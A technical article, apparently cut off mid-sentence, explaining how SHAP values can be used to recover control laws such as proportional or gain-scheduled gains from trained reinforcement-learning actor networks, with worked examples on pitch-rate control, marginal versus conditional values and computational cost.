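# Using SHAP to recover control laws from a trained reinforcement-learning policy

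## Control policies, control laws and Shapley values

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a machine or a simulation of one, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. The result is usually a neural network that turns measurements into actuator commands. An engineer can watch such a network track an aircraft's every manoeuvre closely and still not know what rule it follows, because inspecting the weights reveals almost nothing about it. For example, *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology (van Zijl, 2022), mentions an attitude controller with nine inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and six outputs, which has 5,056 weights and 134 biases.

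Conventional controllers are much easier to read than trained networks. Many are short formulas with a few numbers that an engineer can check against the physics of the aircraft and adjust by hand. Recovering a control law means finding such a formula behind a trained network, or finding that no simple formula fits. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) can help by splitting each output of a model into one share per input. If an input's share increases linearly with the input, the network is probably applying a fixed gain to it.

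### A pitch-rate controller

Van Zijl's example is a simulated Cessna Citation, a small business jet. The pitch rate, $q$, is how fast the nose rises or falls, in degrees per second. An outer controller compares the aircraft's altitude with the planned altitude and calculates a desired pitch rate, called the reference, $q_{ref}$. An inner controller, trained by reinforcement learning, must then move the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, so that $q$ follows $q_{ref}$.

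The simulation runs at 50 steps a second. At each step the inner controller receives the pitch rate, the angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing), the pitch angle of the nose, and the tracking error $e = q - q_{ref}$. The first three belong to the state, the set of quantities that describe what the aircraft is doing. The output is an elevator deflection, measured from the trim setting that holds the aircraft in steady flight. The deflection changes the pitch rate, and the new measurement goes back into the controller, forming a feedback loop.

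The error is $e = q - q_{ref}$, so a positive error means the nose is rising too fast. A positive elevator deflection pushes the nose down, so the stabilising response to a positive error is a positive deflection. Control textbooks usually define the error as reference minus measurement, which flips the sign of every gain on the error.

The policy is the function from inputs to command, $u_t = \pi(x_t, x^{ref}_t)$, where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $x^{ref}_t$ is the reference and $u_t$ is the command. Many algorithms for continuous control train two networks together, one of which, the actor, holds the policy. Van Zijl's actor is small, with one hidden layer of ten neurons. Some policies give a probability distribution over commands instead of a single command. For these, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) propose in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley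 Values* that the analysis can use the mean of the distribution as the policy's output.

The second network is the critic, and its job only makes sense in terms of the reward. For the pitch-rate controller the reward at each step is the negative squared error, $-(q - q_{ref})^2$, so the best possible score is zero. Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

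$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Van Zijl sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.8. At 50 steps a second, a reward that arrives a fifth of a second after the next one counts only about a tenth as much, so the controller learns to optimise almost only for the immediate future. The critic estimates this return or, in van Zijl's algorithm, its derivatives with respect to the state. The training procedure uses the estimate to adjust the actor's weights so that its commands lead to a higher return.

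### What a recovered law could look like

The simplest candidate is a proportional law:

$$u = K e$$

The constant $K$ is the gain. With $K = 0.5$ and an error of 2 degrees per second, the command is 1 degree of elevator. Proportional control leaves a steady-state error, as Bernhardsson and Åström describe in *Control System Design*. The command is $K$ times the error, so if holding the reference takes a non-zero command, the error cannot settle at zero. Engineers first added a constant to the command and adjusted it by hand. They later automated the adjustment, and this became the integral term.

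Adding a term for the rate of change of the error as well gives the PID law (proportional, integral, derivative), which the Lund University lecture slides *PID Control* present as the most common controller:

$$u(t) = k_p\, e(t) + k_i \int_{t_0}^{t} e(\tau)\, d\tau + k_d\, \frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $e$ is the reference minus the measurement, the textbook convention. An actor like van Zijl's has no memory of earlier steps, so it can reproduce the integral term only if the accumulated error is among its inputs. Derivative action is easier to obtain, because in wings-level flight the pitch rate is the derivative of the pitch angle. A law with one term in each therefore already has the form of proportional-plus-derivative control of the angle.

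In both formulas the gains are constants, and for an aircraft this is often not good enough. A deflected surface produces a torque that grows with the square of the airspeed, so a gain that suits cruising flight is too strong at high speed and too weak at low speed. Gain scheduling changes the gains with the operating condition. In modern airliners, according to van Zijl, this typically means switching between several linear controllers, each tuned around its own operating point. PX4's *Controller Diagrams*, from the documentation of an open-source autopilot for drones, gives a continuous version. For the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, it reads:

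$$\delta_a = \frac{V_{I0}^2}{V_I^2}\, \delta_{PI} + \frac{V_{T0}}{V_T}\, \delta_{FF}$$

$V_I$ is the indicated airspeed, $V_T$ is the true airspeed, and the subscript 0 marks their values at trim. The term $\delta_{PI}$ is the output of a proportional-plus-integral law, and $\delta_{FF}$ is a feedforward command that depends on the desired roll rate and offsets the natural damping of the air. For a drone tuned at 20 m/s and flying near sea level, where the two airspeeds agree, the law multiplies the proportional-plus-integral part by 0.64 at 25 m/s and by 1.78 at 15 m/s. According to PX4, a tightly tuned aircraft without this correction will oscillate at higher speeds or track poorly at lower ones.

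A recovered law need not match any of these exactly, but someone must be able to write it down and test it. It might be a weighted sum of the error and a few states, such as $u = 2e + q$, with gains that no textbook procedure would have produced.

### Dividing a payoff among players

SHAP borrows its arithmetic from cooperative game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should divide a payoff that they earn together when some contribute more than others. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes his answer as each player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Let $F$ be the set of all $n$ players and $v(C)$ the payoff that a coalition $C$ can earn without the others. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

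$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big( v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C) \big)$$

The bracket on the right is what player $i$ adds by joining coalition $C$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $C$ have arrived before $i$ when the players arrive in random order. Player $i$'s Shapley value is therefore the average of what $i$ adds on arrival, taken over every possible order of the players.

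Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a parliament of 100 seats in which parties A and B hold 49 each and party C holds 2. Any two parties together have the majority needed to win a vote. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always turns it from a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third, and party C has as much power over a vote as A or B.

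Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions at once:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole payoff, less whatever the game pays with no players in it.
- **Symmetry:** two players who always add the same amount receive the same share.
- **Nullity:** a player who never adds anything receives nothing.
- **Linearity:** if two games merge into one weighted sum, each player's share is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

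The proof determines how to divide the total payoff among the players once every coalition's payoff is known. It does not specify how to assign payoffs to coalitions, which is the difficult part for a neural network.

### From players to inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the inputs of a model the players and the output of the model the payoff. A coalition is then a set of inputs whose values are known, and its payoff is the output to expect when only those values are known. With no inputs known, this is the average output, the base value. With all of them known, it is the actual output. The SHAP values $\phi_i$ fill the gap between the two:

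$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

The model's output equals the base value plus the sum of the SHAP values. Here $f$ is the model (for a controller, the actor), $x$ is the current input, $\phi_0$ is the base value and $M$ is the number of inputs.

Lundberg and Lee noticed that six existing explanation methods shared this additive form but assigned the shares differently. They wanted the shares to have three properties. Local accuracy requires that the shares add up to the actual output, and missingness requires that an absent input get no share. Consistency requires that an input's share not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes the same or more, whatever the other inputs do. Within the additive form, only the Shapley values have all three properties. A network cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap from background data, and the choice of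 these data affects the result. An exact calculation also needs an expected output for each of the $2^M$ sets of known inputs, so most programs approximate.

As an example, let the control law be $u = 2e + q$, where $e$ is again the measured pitch rate minus the reference. Over the background data, $e$ averages 0 and $q$ averages 1, and at the current step $e = 1.5$ and $q = 3$. We replace each unknown input with its background average, which is valid here because the law is linear and the replacement doesn't depend on the known inputs.

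| Known inputs | Expected command |
|---|---|
| none | 2 × 0 + 1 = 1 |
| $e$ only | 2 × 1.5 + 1 = 4 |
| $q$ only | 2 × 0 + 3 = 3 |
| both | 2 × 1.5 + 3 = 6 |

Adding $e$ first raises the expected command from 1 to 4, and adding it after $q$ raises the expected command from 3 to 6. Both increases are 3, so the SHAP value of $e$ is 3. The same reasoning gives $q$ a SHAP value of 2. The base value is 1, so the base value and the two SHAP values add up to the command, 1 + 3 + 2 = 6.

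The pitch-rate term in the formula is 3, but its SHAP value is 2 because SHAP measures contributions relative to the average, not zero. The remaining 1 is included in the base value. For any linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, with absent inputs filled in this way, the SHAP value of input $i$ is $w_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is its background average. The weight $w_i$, the gain an engineer wants, is the slope of the SHAP value plotted against $x_i$. The printed version of this result in Lundberg and Lee gives the base value as $b$, which is true only when the weighted averages of the inputs sum to zero. In the example, $b$ is 0 and the base value is 1.

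### One command and the whole policy

The four numbers 1, 3, 2 and 6 explain one command at one instant, which is called a local explanation. Van Zijl gives a real example from 57.24 seconds into the training of the pitch-rate controller. The base value was 0.184 degrees of elevator. The pitch rate contributed −0.476, the pitch angle +0.284, the angle of attack −0.062 and the tracking error +0.046, for a command of −0.024 degrees relative to trim. The tracking error was only 0.048 degrees per second at that moment, so its contribution would have been small even if the controller responded to it with a large gain.

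A global explanation describes how the inputs affect the commands across the states that the controller meets. Recovering a control law requires this kind of explanation because a law has to hold at more than one state. At a single state, an input can have the same SHAP value under two different laws. Suppose the law in the example were $u = q\,e$, a crude form of gain scheduling in which the gain on the error equals the pitch rate, and that $e$ and $q$ are uncorrelated in the background data. At the same state, $e = 1.5$ and $q = 3$, the error adds 1.5 to the expected command if it is included before the pitch rate and 4.5 if it is included after. Its SHAP value is the average, 3, the same as under $u = 2e + q$.

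So a SHAP value of 3 for the error is consistent with both a fixed gain and a scheduled one, but a second state can distinguish them. If the error stays at 1.5 and the pitch rate drops to 1, the SHAP value of the error stays at 3 under $u = 2e + q$ but falls to 1.5 under $u = q\,e$. With a few hundred states, the pattern of SHAP values against inputs begins to show the form of the law.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (2021), Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering used SHAP to examine a simulated car's control policy both at a single point and along a whole route. The command runs from −1 for maximum braking to 1 for maximum acceleration. At 270 metres along a test route, the base value was 0.08 and the car's speed, 21.7 m/s, contributed −0.78. They also plotted all seven inputs along the whole route, colouring each curve by that input's SHAP value to show how its influence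 changed.

### Why the analysis goes to the actor

An actor-critic system contains at least two networks, and SHAP could be applied to either. Only the actor holds the policy; the other components support learning. Liessner and colleagues analyse the actor, which maps the state to the command, because it is the only network still used after training. Van Zijl gives the same reason for a more complicated system, which also includes a continuously updated model of the aircraft.

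For the car, the critic, $Q(s, a)$, estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training reduces the squared gap between that estimate and the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The actor learns by minimising $-Q(s, \pi(s))$, which adjusts its weights to produce commands with higher estimated returns. The critic therefore affects the commands only through the actor's weights. Van Zijl's controller continues to learn in flight, so its critic keeps changing the actor's weights, but at any instant the command still comes from the actor alone.

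Running SHAP on the critic would explain predicted outcomes rather than the agent's behaviour, a distinction made by Beechey and colleagues. In their example, a self-driving car follows the arrows on road signs that also show the distance to the destination. The distance does not affect which way the car turns, but it is very useful for predicting how long the journey will take. It could therefore have a large SHAP value for a critic trained on such journeys, and an engineer who mistook this for a fact about the steering would write a control law with a term that the car does not use.

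## Choosing the inputs, the output and the background data

SHAP values depend on which number is treated as the output, which coordinates describe the inputs, and which recorded states replace absent inputs. Two engineers who make these choices differently can read gains of opposite sign from the same actor without either making a mistake. A SHAP plot is hard to interpret and impossible to reproduce unless the choices are reported.

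### The output

A deterministic actor always returns the same command for the same inputs, so there is only one command to explain. A stochastic actor draws its command at random. If SHAP divides the drawn command among the inputs, the shares must add up to a noisy number, and inputs that did not cause the noise receive part of it. Beechey and colleagues propose using the mean command as the output, which avoids this noise.

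Many actors pass their result through a squashing function, usually tanh, to keep the command within the actuator's limits. For example, if an actor computes $z = e + q$ and sends $u = \tanh(z)$, the gain on $e$ before the tanh is 1 at every state. After the tanh, the gain is $1 - \tanh^2(z)$, which is 1 at $z = 0$ but only 0.07 at $z = 2$. The smaller gain is correct for the actuator, which at $z = 2$ is close to its limit and can hardly move further, but it mixes the control law with the limit. An engineer who wants a formula will usually do better to analyse $z$ and put the tanh back when testing the recovered law.

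With a stochastic actor, the order of squashing and averaging also matters. If $z$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the tanh of the mean is 0.76, while the mean of the tanh is about 0.55. A controller that runs without noise after training sends the tanh of the mean.

Adding a constant trim deflection to a command like van Zijl's shifts the base value by that constant and leaves every SHAP value unchanged, because the constant adds equally to the expected output for every set of known inputs. If the trim deflection comes from a table indexed by airspeed, adding it to the command also adds a contribution to airspeed's SHAP value that comes from the table rather than the actor.

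Neural networks usually receive and return normalised numbers, so a gain between two of them must be converted before it has physical meaning. If the software divides the error by 10 degrees per second before it enters the actor and multiplies the output by 15 degrees afterwards, a normalised gain of 0.4 is 0.4 × 15 / 10 = 0.6 degrees of elevator per degree per second.

An actor with several outputs has a separate set of SHAP values for each. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues studied a simulated lunar lander and five simulated robots that swim, hop or run, with two to eight commands each. They divided the SHAP values for each command by that command's standard deviation to compare values across commands. This scaling helps rank the inputs, but anyone who wants gains has to reverse it by multiplying by the same standard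 deviation.

### The inputs

A gain is the change in command per unit change in one input with the other inputs held fixed. It therefore depends on what the other inputs are. Let a pitch-rate controller follow the law

$$u = a\,q + b\,r$$

where $q$ is the measured pitch rate and $r$ its reference. Now describe the same controller in terms of $q$ and the tracking error $e = q - r$. Substituting $r = q - e$ gives

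$$u = (a + b)\,q - b\,e$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = -1.0$, the gain on $q$ changes from +0.8 to −0.2, although every command stays the same. The table adds a third choice of inputs and gives the SHAP values at $q = 3$ and $r = 2$, using background data in which $q$ and $r$ both average 1.

| Inputs | Law | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| $q$, $r$ | $u = 0.8q - r$ | $q$: +1.6, $r$: −1.0 |
| $q$, $e$ | $u = -0.2q + e$ | $q$: −0.4, $e$: +1.0 |
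| $e$, $r$ | $u = 0.8e - 0.2r$ | $e$: +0.8, $r$: −0.2 |

In all three rows the base value is −0.2 and the command is 0.4.

The gain on the pitch rate $q$ depends on whether the reference or the error $e$ is held fixed. The same controller can have a gain of +0.8 with the reference fixed and −0.2 with the error fixed, which requires the reference to move with $q$. Because a positive elevator deflection pushes the nose down, the first gain looks like healthy damping and the second looks like a controller that makes the motion worse. When a gust raises the nose and the reference doesn't move, $q$ and $e$ rise together, so the gain of −0.2 on $q$ and the gain of 1.0 on $e$ add up to a response of 0.8 per unit. Van Zijl's actor receives $q$ and $e$, so an engineer who wants to know how strongly it damps a disturbance has to add its gains on both.

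The same conversion works for any invertible linear change of inputs. If the new inputs are $x' = Tx$ and the old gains form the row vector $k$, the new gains are $kT^{-1}$. An analyst can also put a short conversion function in front of the actor and run SHAP on the combination, so the analysis can use different coordinates from training.

Other changes to the inputs have no such simple conversion. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept an income classifier fixed, grouped people's ages into 12 intervals and replaced each age with the median of its interval. For one person in their data, age dropped from the most important input to the fifth. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a comparison of SHAP with another explanation method, grouping a numerical input changed the predicted class in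 only 0.8 to 5.8 per cent of cases but materially changed the SHAP value in a large majority. Grouping discards information and so alters the numbers that reach the model, but the change from $r$ to $e$ can reverse a sign even though it loses no information.

### The background data

The choice of background data determines the base value, which is what SHAP compares each command with. One option is to record the states that the trained policy visits. Beechey and colleagues use the distribution of states that the policy settles into over a long run, so the base value is the policy's average command in ordinary operation. Another option is the reset distribution, from which the starting states of training episodes are drawn. A third is a single trim point. The base value is then the command at trim, and each SHAP value is a share of the command's departure from it.

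Let the law be $u = 2e + q$ again, where $e$ is the measured pitch rate minus the reference, and let the current state be $e = 1.5$ and $q = 3$. In this example's reset states, the aircraft flies level ($q = 0$) and the reference pitch rate is 1, so $e = -1$.

| Background data | Average $e$ | Average $q$ | Base value | SHAP value of $e$ | SHAP value of $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States along trajectories | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
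| Reset states | −1 | 0 | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| Trim point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The command is 6 in every row. Because the law is linear, changing the background data shifts all the SHAP values of an input by the same amount and doesn't change the slopes, which are 2 for $e$ and 1 for $q$.

Gain scheduling removes this protection. For the scheduled law $u = q\,e$, with $e$ averaging zero and uncorrelated with $q$ in the background data, the four sets of known inputs give

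$$\phi_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{q} + q)\,e$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the background average of the pitch rate. At $q = 3$ the true gain is 3. With trajectory data that average 1 the SHAP value of the error grows by only 2 per unit of error, and with a trim point at $q = 0$ it grows by 1.5. The missing part is in the share of $q$, because the Shapley formula splits the effect of a product between its factors. An engineer who compares a recovered schedule with a known one therefore needs to know the background average as well as the slope.

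The amount of background data seems to matter less than one might expect. Engelhardt and colleagues recorded ten episodes for each of their six tasks, which gave about 1,700 states for the lander and 10,000 for each robot. They reduced these to sets of 1 to 1,000 states, either by random sampling or by clustering, which replaces each group of similar states with its centre. Using these sets as background data, they calculated SHAP values for 1,000 other states and measured how much the values from sets of up to 100 states differed from those from a set of 1,000.

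With random sampling, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of background states, and clustering gave smaller errors. For the lander, their fitted curves imply that the error at 100 states is about 5 per cent of a command's standard deviation with sampling and about 1 per cent with clustering. They judged five states to be enough, requiring only that the error be well below the spread of the SHAP values themselves, which is a loose standard for reading a gain to two digits. Their small and large sets came from the same episodes, so the experiment shows how many states to draw from a given distribution but not which distribution to use.

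### Inputs that never vary

Suppose that an input $i$ has the value $c$ in all the background data and in every state to be explained. Take any set $C$ of other known inputs. If $i$ is known, the actor receives $c$. If $i$ is absent, the software fills it in from the background data, which contain only $c$, so the actor receives $c$ again. Hence

$$v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C) = 0 \quad \text{for every } C$$

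and the marginal SHAP value, an average of these differences, is zero. Nothing in the argument depends on the actor. In the linear case the formula $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$ shows the same thing, because $x_i - \bar{x}_i = c - c = 0$ whatever the weight $w_i$.

In the law $u = 0.8q - r$, the reference $r$ has a gain of −1. If the reference stays at zero throughout a recorded flight, every SHAP value of $r$ is zero and the plot shows a single dot, even though the actor uses the reference. Constant references are common in flight control, such as the sideslip reference in a study of flight near the stall.

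Varying an input in the SHAP data helps only if the input also varied during training. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so if a reference was zero throughout training, ordinary gradient steps left its weights at their random starting values. Varying the reference afterwards would produce a gain that is an artefact of the initialisation.

### Marginal and conditional values

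Filling in an absent input from the background data leaves one more decision, which is whether the known inputs should influence what fills the gap. Marginal SHAP values ignore them. Conditional SHAP values use only the values that the absent inputs tend to take when the known inputs are what they are. For a set $C$ of known inputs,

$$v_{\text{marg}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_C, X_{\bar{C}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_C = x_C\big]$$

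where $\bar{C}$ stands for the absent inputs. Part of the literature calls the first kind interventional and the second observational. When the inputs are independent of each other, the two are equal.

In a feedback loop, the inputs are rarely independent. In this example, the actor follows $u = -2e$, where $e$ is the measured pitch rate $q$ minus the reference, and a positive command $u$ raises the nose. For a given $e$, the command does not depend on $q$. The two inputs $e$ and $q$ are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so the expected error at a known pitch rate is $0.9q$.

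| Known inputs | Expected command, marginal | Expected command, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $e$ only | $-2e$ | $-2e$ |
| $q$ only | 0 | $-1.8q$ |
| both | $-2e$ | $-2e$ |

The only difference is in the third row. A known pitch rate says a lot about the error, and the conditional calculation passes this information on to the command. Averaging over the two orders, the marginal SHAP values are $-2e$ for the error and 0 for the pitch rate. The conditional SHAP value of the pitch rate is

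$$\phi_q = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-1.8q - 0) + (-2e + 2e)\big] = -0.9q$$

and that of the error is $-2e + 0.9q$. A dependence plot of the conditional values would show a clean line with slope −0.9 for an input that the actor does not use. For the error it would show a cloud of points with an average slope of −1.19, where the true gain is −2.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the general argument for marginal values. They distinguish quantities in the world from the numbers fed into an algorithm. The pitch rate and the error move together in the world, but an analyst can change one input to the algorithm and leave the others alone, which shows how the algorithm uses that input. Setting an input by hand breaks its link to the others, so the absent inputs should keep their usual joint distribution.

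Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and used the marginal expectation as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues regard the approximation as the correct quantity and warn against "improving" it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose, and they tested two cases with different purposes. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and reset up to ten of each applicant's inputs to the average, in the order of their SHAP values. The predicted risk fell much further when marginal values set the order. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and ranked the genes by their SHAP values. Conditional values identified more of the 40, because they spread credit to correlated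 genes that the model had left out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy".

Reading gains from the actor is a case of the first kind, because the actor is the object of study and a gain is by definition the response to one input with the others held fixed. Chen and colleagues note that, for a linear law, the formula $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$ holds for marginal SHAP values even when the inputs are correlated, so the slope of those values against $x_i$ is still the gain $w_i$.

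An example from Beechey and colleagues, who prefer conditional values, shows how badly these values can mislead when the aim is to recover a control law. Their self-driving car, which follows arrows on road signs, passes two junctions. The first sign has a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the second has a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. Each distance occurs with only one arrow, so either input is enough to predict the turn. The conditional SHAP values for the chosen turn are therefore 0.25 for the arrow and 0.25 for the distance, even if the car steers by the arrow alone. In that case, the marginal values are 0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance.

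### States that the closed loop never visits

A drawback of marginal values is that the software calculates them by combining inputs from different moments, and many of the combinations could never occur. In the example with correlation 0.9, the difference between $e$ and $q$ has a standard deviation of 0.45 in the closed loop, but 1.41 when $e$ and $q$ come from different recorded states. About a third of these mixed pairs differ by more than three times the closed-loop standard deviation, compared with about 0.3% of pairs from the same state.

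Impossible states do no harm when the actor is linear, because it applies the same formula to every state. A neural network has never been trained on such states, so its output there can be almost anything, and SHAP gives these outputs the same weight as the rest when it averages.

Beechey and colleagues choose conditional values mainly because marginal values can depend on invalid states. In their view, a change in behaviour has no clear interpretation if one of the two states being compared is invalid. They also doubt that it matters much that marginal values give unused inputs a zero, because a neural network tends to use every input to some degree. And they prove that, among all functions of the known inputs, the conditional expectation comes closest to the policy's mean command in squared error. That proof concerns predicting the command from partial information, which is not the aim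 of an engineer trying to recover a gain, but the objection about invalid states still applies to marginal values.

Changing the input coordinates can remove much of the problem. Suppose a controller tracks well, so that the reference $r$ has a standard deviation of 1 degree per second and the error $e$, which varies independently of $r$, has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the inputs are $r$ and the pitch rate $q = e + r$, mixing recorded values produces errors of around 1.4 degrees per second, about fourteen times the typical error in the loop. If the inputs are $e$ and $r$, mixing combines an ordinary error with an ordinary reference, so the resulting pitch rate is also ordinary. For a law that is close to linear, the engineer can then convert the gains back to the original inputs. Restricting the background data to one flight condition also helps, because states that lie close together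 produce less extreme mixtures, but the result then holds only for that condition.

Conditional values avoid impossible states but are harder to compute than marginal values, which need only the policy and a table of states. Chen and colleagues calculate conditional values for linear models by assuming that the inputs are jointly Gaussian, and even then the time needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For reinforcement learning, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains a second network to predict the policy's average behaviour when some inputs are hidden. This network's training data should come from the policy under study, because recordings of an earlier version have a different distribution. If the policy keeps learning, the second network must be updated too.

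### Causal values and the robotic lever

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a third way to fill in absent inputs. It uses the values they would be likely to take if someone set the known inputs by hand in the real world, where a change in one input can cause a change in another. Each causal SHAP value then has two parts. The direct effect is the change in output when one input changes and the distribution of the absent inputs stays as it was. The indirect effect is the further change in output because the absent inputs respond.

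For example, one model predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the season and the weather. It predicted about 6,100 rentals for a day in October 2012 and about 6,200 for a day in December 2012, both with a temperature of about 13 °C. Marginal values give nearly the same explanation for both days, based on the temperature. Causal values also attribute part of each prediction to the season, since 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

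Causal SHAP values depend on the causal structure, which the analyst has to supply, at least as a partial order of the inputs. For $u = -2e$ with a correlation of 0.9 between the error $e$ and the pitch rate $q$, the conditional SHAP value of $q$ is $-0.9q$ under any structure. The causal SHAP value of $q$ is $-0.9q$ if the pitch rate influences the error, and zero if the error influences the pitch rate or a third quantity drives both. Heskes and colleagues criticise marginal SHAP values because these values can only represent direct effects. This is an advantage when recovering gains, since a gain on the actor's input is a direct effect.

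In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) compared the two kinds of Shapley value on a real robot arm. The arm had to move a lever from a random starting angle to a random target at least 0.4 radians away. The reward was −1 at every step until the lever was within 0.025 radians of the target, and 0 after that. They trained the policy in a fast simulator and then in a more realistic one, using an actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic actor.

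The actor has eight inputs: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the end of the arm to the lever, and the current and target angles of the lever. Three of its four outputs move the joints. The gripper opens if the fourth is zero or positive and closes if it is negative. SHAP divides the value of this fourth output among the inputs, although the gripper's action depends only on its sign.

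For the marginal values, the researchers used KernelSHAP, the standard approximation by Lundberg and Lee. For the causal values they had to put the inputs in order:

1. the target angle of the lever
2. the three joint angles
3. the gripper opening and the two distances
4. the current angle of the lever

The analysis assumed that inputs on the same level influence each other and that there is no hidden common cause. The order was partly a compromise, because the software required a place for the target angle, which has no causal link to any other input. The software also could not let the joint angles affect the distances without also letting them affect the gripper opening.

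The background data came from 15 test episodes on the real arm, excluding those that contained the three decisions to be explained. Each decision was a single time step: one while the arm pushed the lever with a closed gripper, one as it grasped the lever, and one as it pulled.

The two methods differed mainly in the values they gave the inputs that locate the arm. Causal SHAP generally assigned larger values to the joint angles, and KernelSHAP to the two distances. The difference was clearest in the pull, where the distances made up more than half of the total magnitude of the KernelSHAP values for three of the four outputs. Causal SHAP gave the current lever angle, which is last in the causal order, lower values than KernelSHAP did in the push, and the lowest of any input in the grasp. Remman and colleagues call the grasp result curious, since the lever's position should matter a great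 deal for grasping it, and suspect that the lever angle's share went to inputs earlier in the order. For each output, the two methods gave the target angle about the same value, as expected if it has only a direct effect.

They conclude that causal explanations can agree better with human intuition. Three time steps of one actor are weak evidence for this, and nobody knew the true law, so the comparison could not show which attribution was closer to it. The definitions of the two methods predict that they will disagree. While the base of the lever stays in one place, the joint angles determine the two distances. KernelSHAP varies the angles and distances separately and measures how the network responds to each, but this combines joint angles with distances that the arm cannot have. Causal SHAP lets the distances change with the joint angles and moves part of the distances' attribution to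 the angles.

A law in the joint angles alone can't be read directly from the causal SHAP values, because their slopes are the wrong size. In the pitch-rate example, where the pitch rate influences the error, the command changes by −1.8 for each unit of pitch rate when the resulting change in the error is included. The direct gain on the pitch rate is 0. The causal SHAP value has a slope of −0.9, halfway between the two, because the Shapley average divides the indirect effect equally between the inputs. It is safer to read the direct gains from marginal values and then substitute the arm's geometry into the law by hand, as with $r = q - e$.

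## Computing the SHAP values and checking them

For a controller with a few inputs, a computer can calculate the marginal SHAP values exactly by trying every set of known inputs. A controller with many inputs requires an approximation. The two most common approximations, KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP, can both return wrong values that still add up to the command.

### Exact values by enumeration

The calculation needs the actor $f$, the state $x$ to be explained and a table of $N$ background states. The actor has $M$ inputs, so there are $2^M$ possible sets of known inputs, including the empty set and the full set.

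1. Choose a set $C$ of known inputs. For each background state $b$, build an artificial state that takes the inputs in $C$ from $x$ and the rest from $b$.
2. Run the actor on these $N$ artificial states and average the commands. The average is $v(C)$.
3. Repeat for every other set.
4. For each input $i$, go through the sets that leave it out, multiply each difference $v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)$ by its weight in the Shapley formula, and add up the results.

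With four inputs, the weight is 1/4 for the empty set, 1/12 for each set of one or two inputs, and 1/4 for the set of three.

For each explained state, the first three steps take $N \times 2^M$ actor evaluations. With 200 background states, that is 3,200 evaluations for 4 inputs and 12,800 for 6. One evaluation of van Zijl's pitch-rate actor, which has four inputs and ten hidden neurons, takes about 50 multiplications, so explaining 1,000 states takes about 160 million, which a laptop can do in seconds. The same evaluations give the SHAP values of every input for every command, because the inputs share the same averages and the actor returns all its commands in one run.

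### What makes the exact calculation expensive

The computation needed for exact SHAP values grows exponentially with the number of inputs but only linearly with the number of background states.

| Inputs | Sets of known inputs | Evaluations per state, 200 background states | Evaluations per state, 400 background states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| 6 | 64 | 12,800 | 25,600 |
| 8 | 256 | 51,200 | 102,400 |
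| 17 | 131,072 | 26 million | 52 million |
| 27 | 134 million | 27 billion | 54 billion |
| 38 | 275 billion | 55 trillion | 110 trillion |

Adding one input doubles the computation, as does doubling the number of background states. Ten more inputs therefore multiply the computation by 1,024, while adding ten background states to an existing 200 increases it by 5 per cent.

The confusion may come from how papers state the amount of computation required. Beechey and Şimşek give it as $2^n$ times the number of possible states, where $n$ is the number of inputs, and the number of possible states can also grow exponentially with $n$. With a fixed sample of background states, the sample size replaces the number of possible states.

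The linear part follows from a result that Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, proved for marginal values. Let $\phi_i(x, b)$ be the SHAP value of input $i$ when the background data consist of the single state $b$. Then

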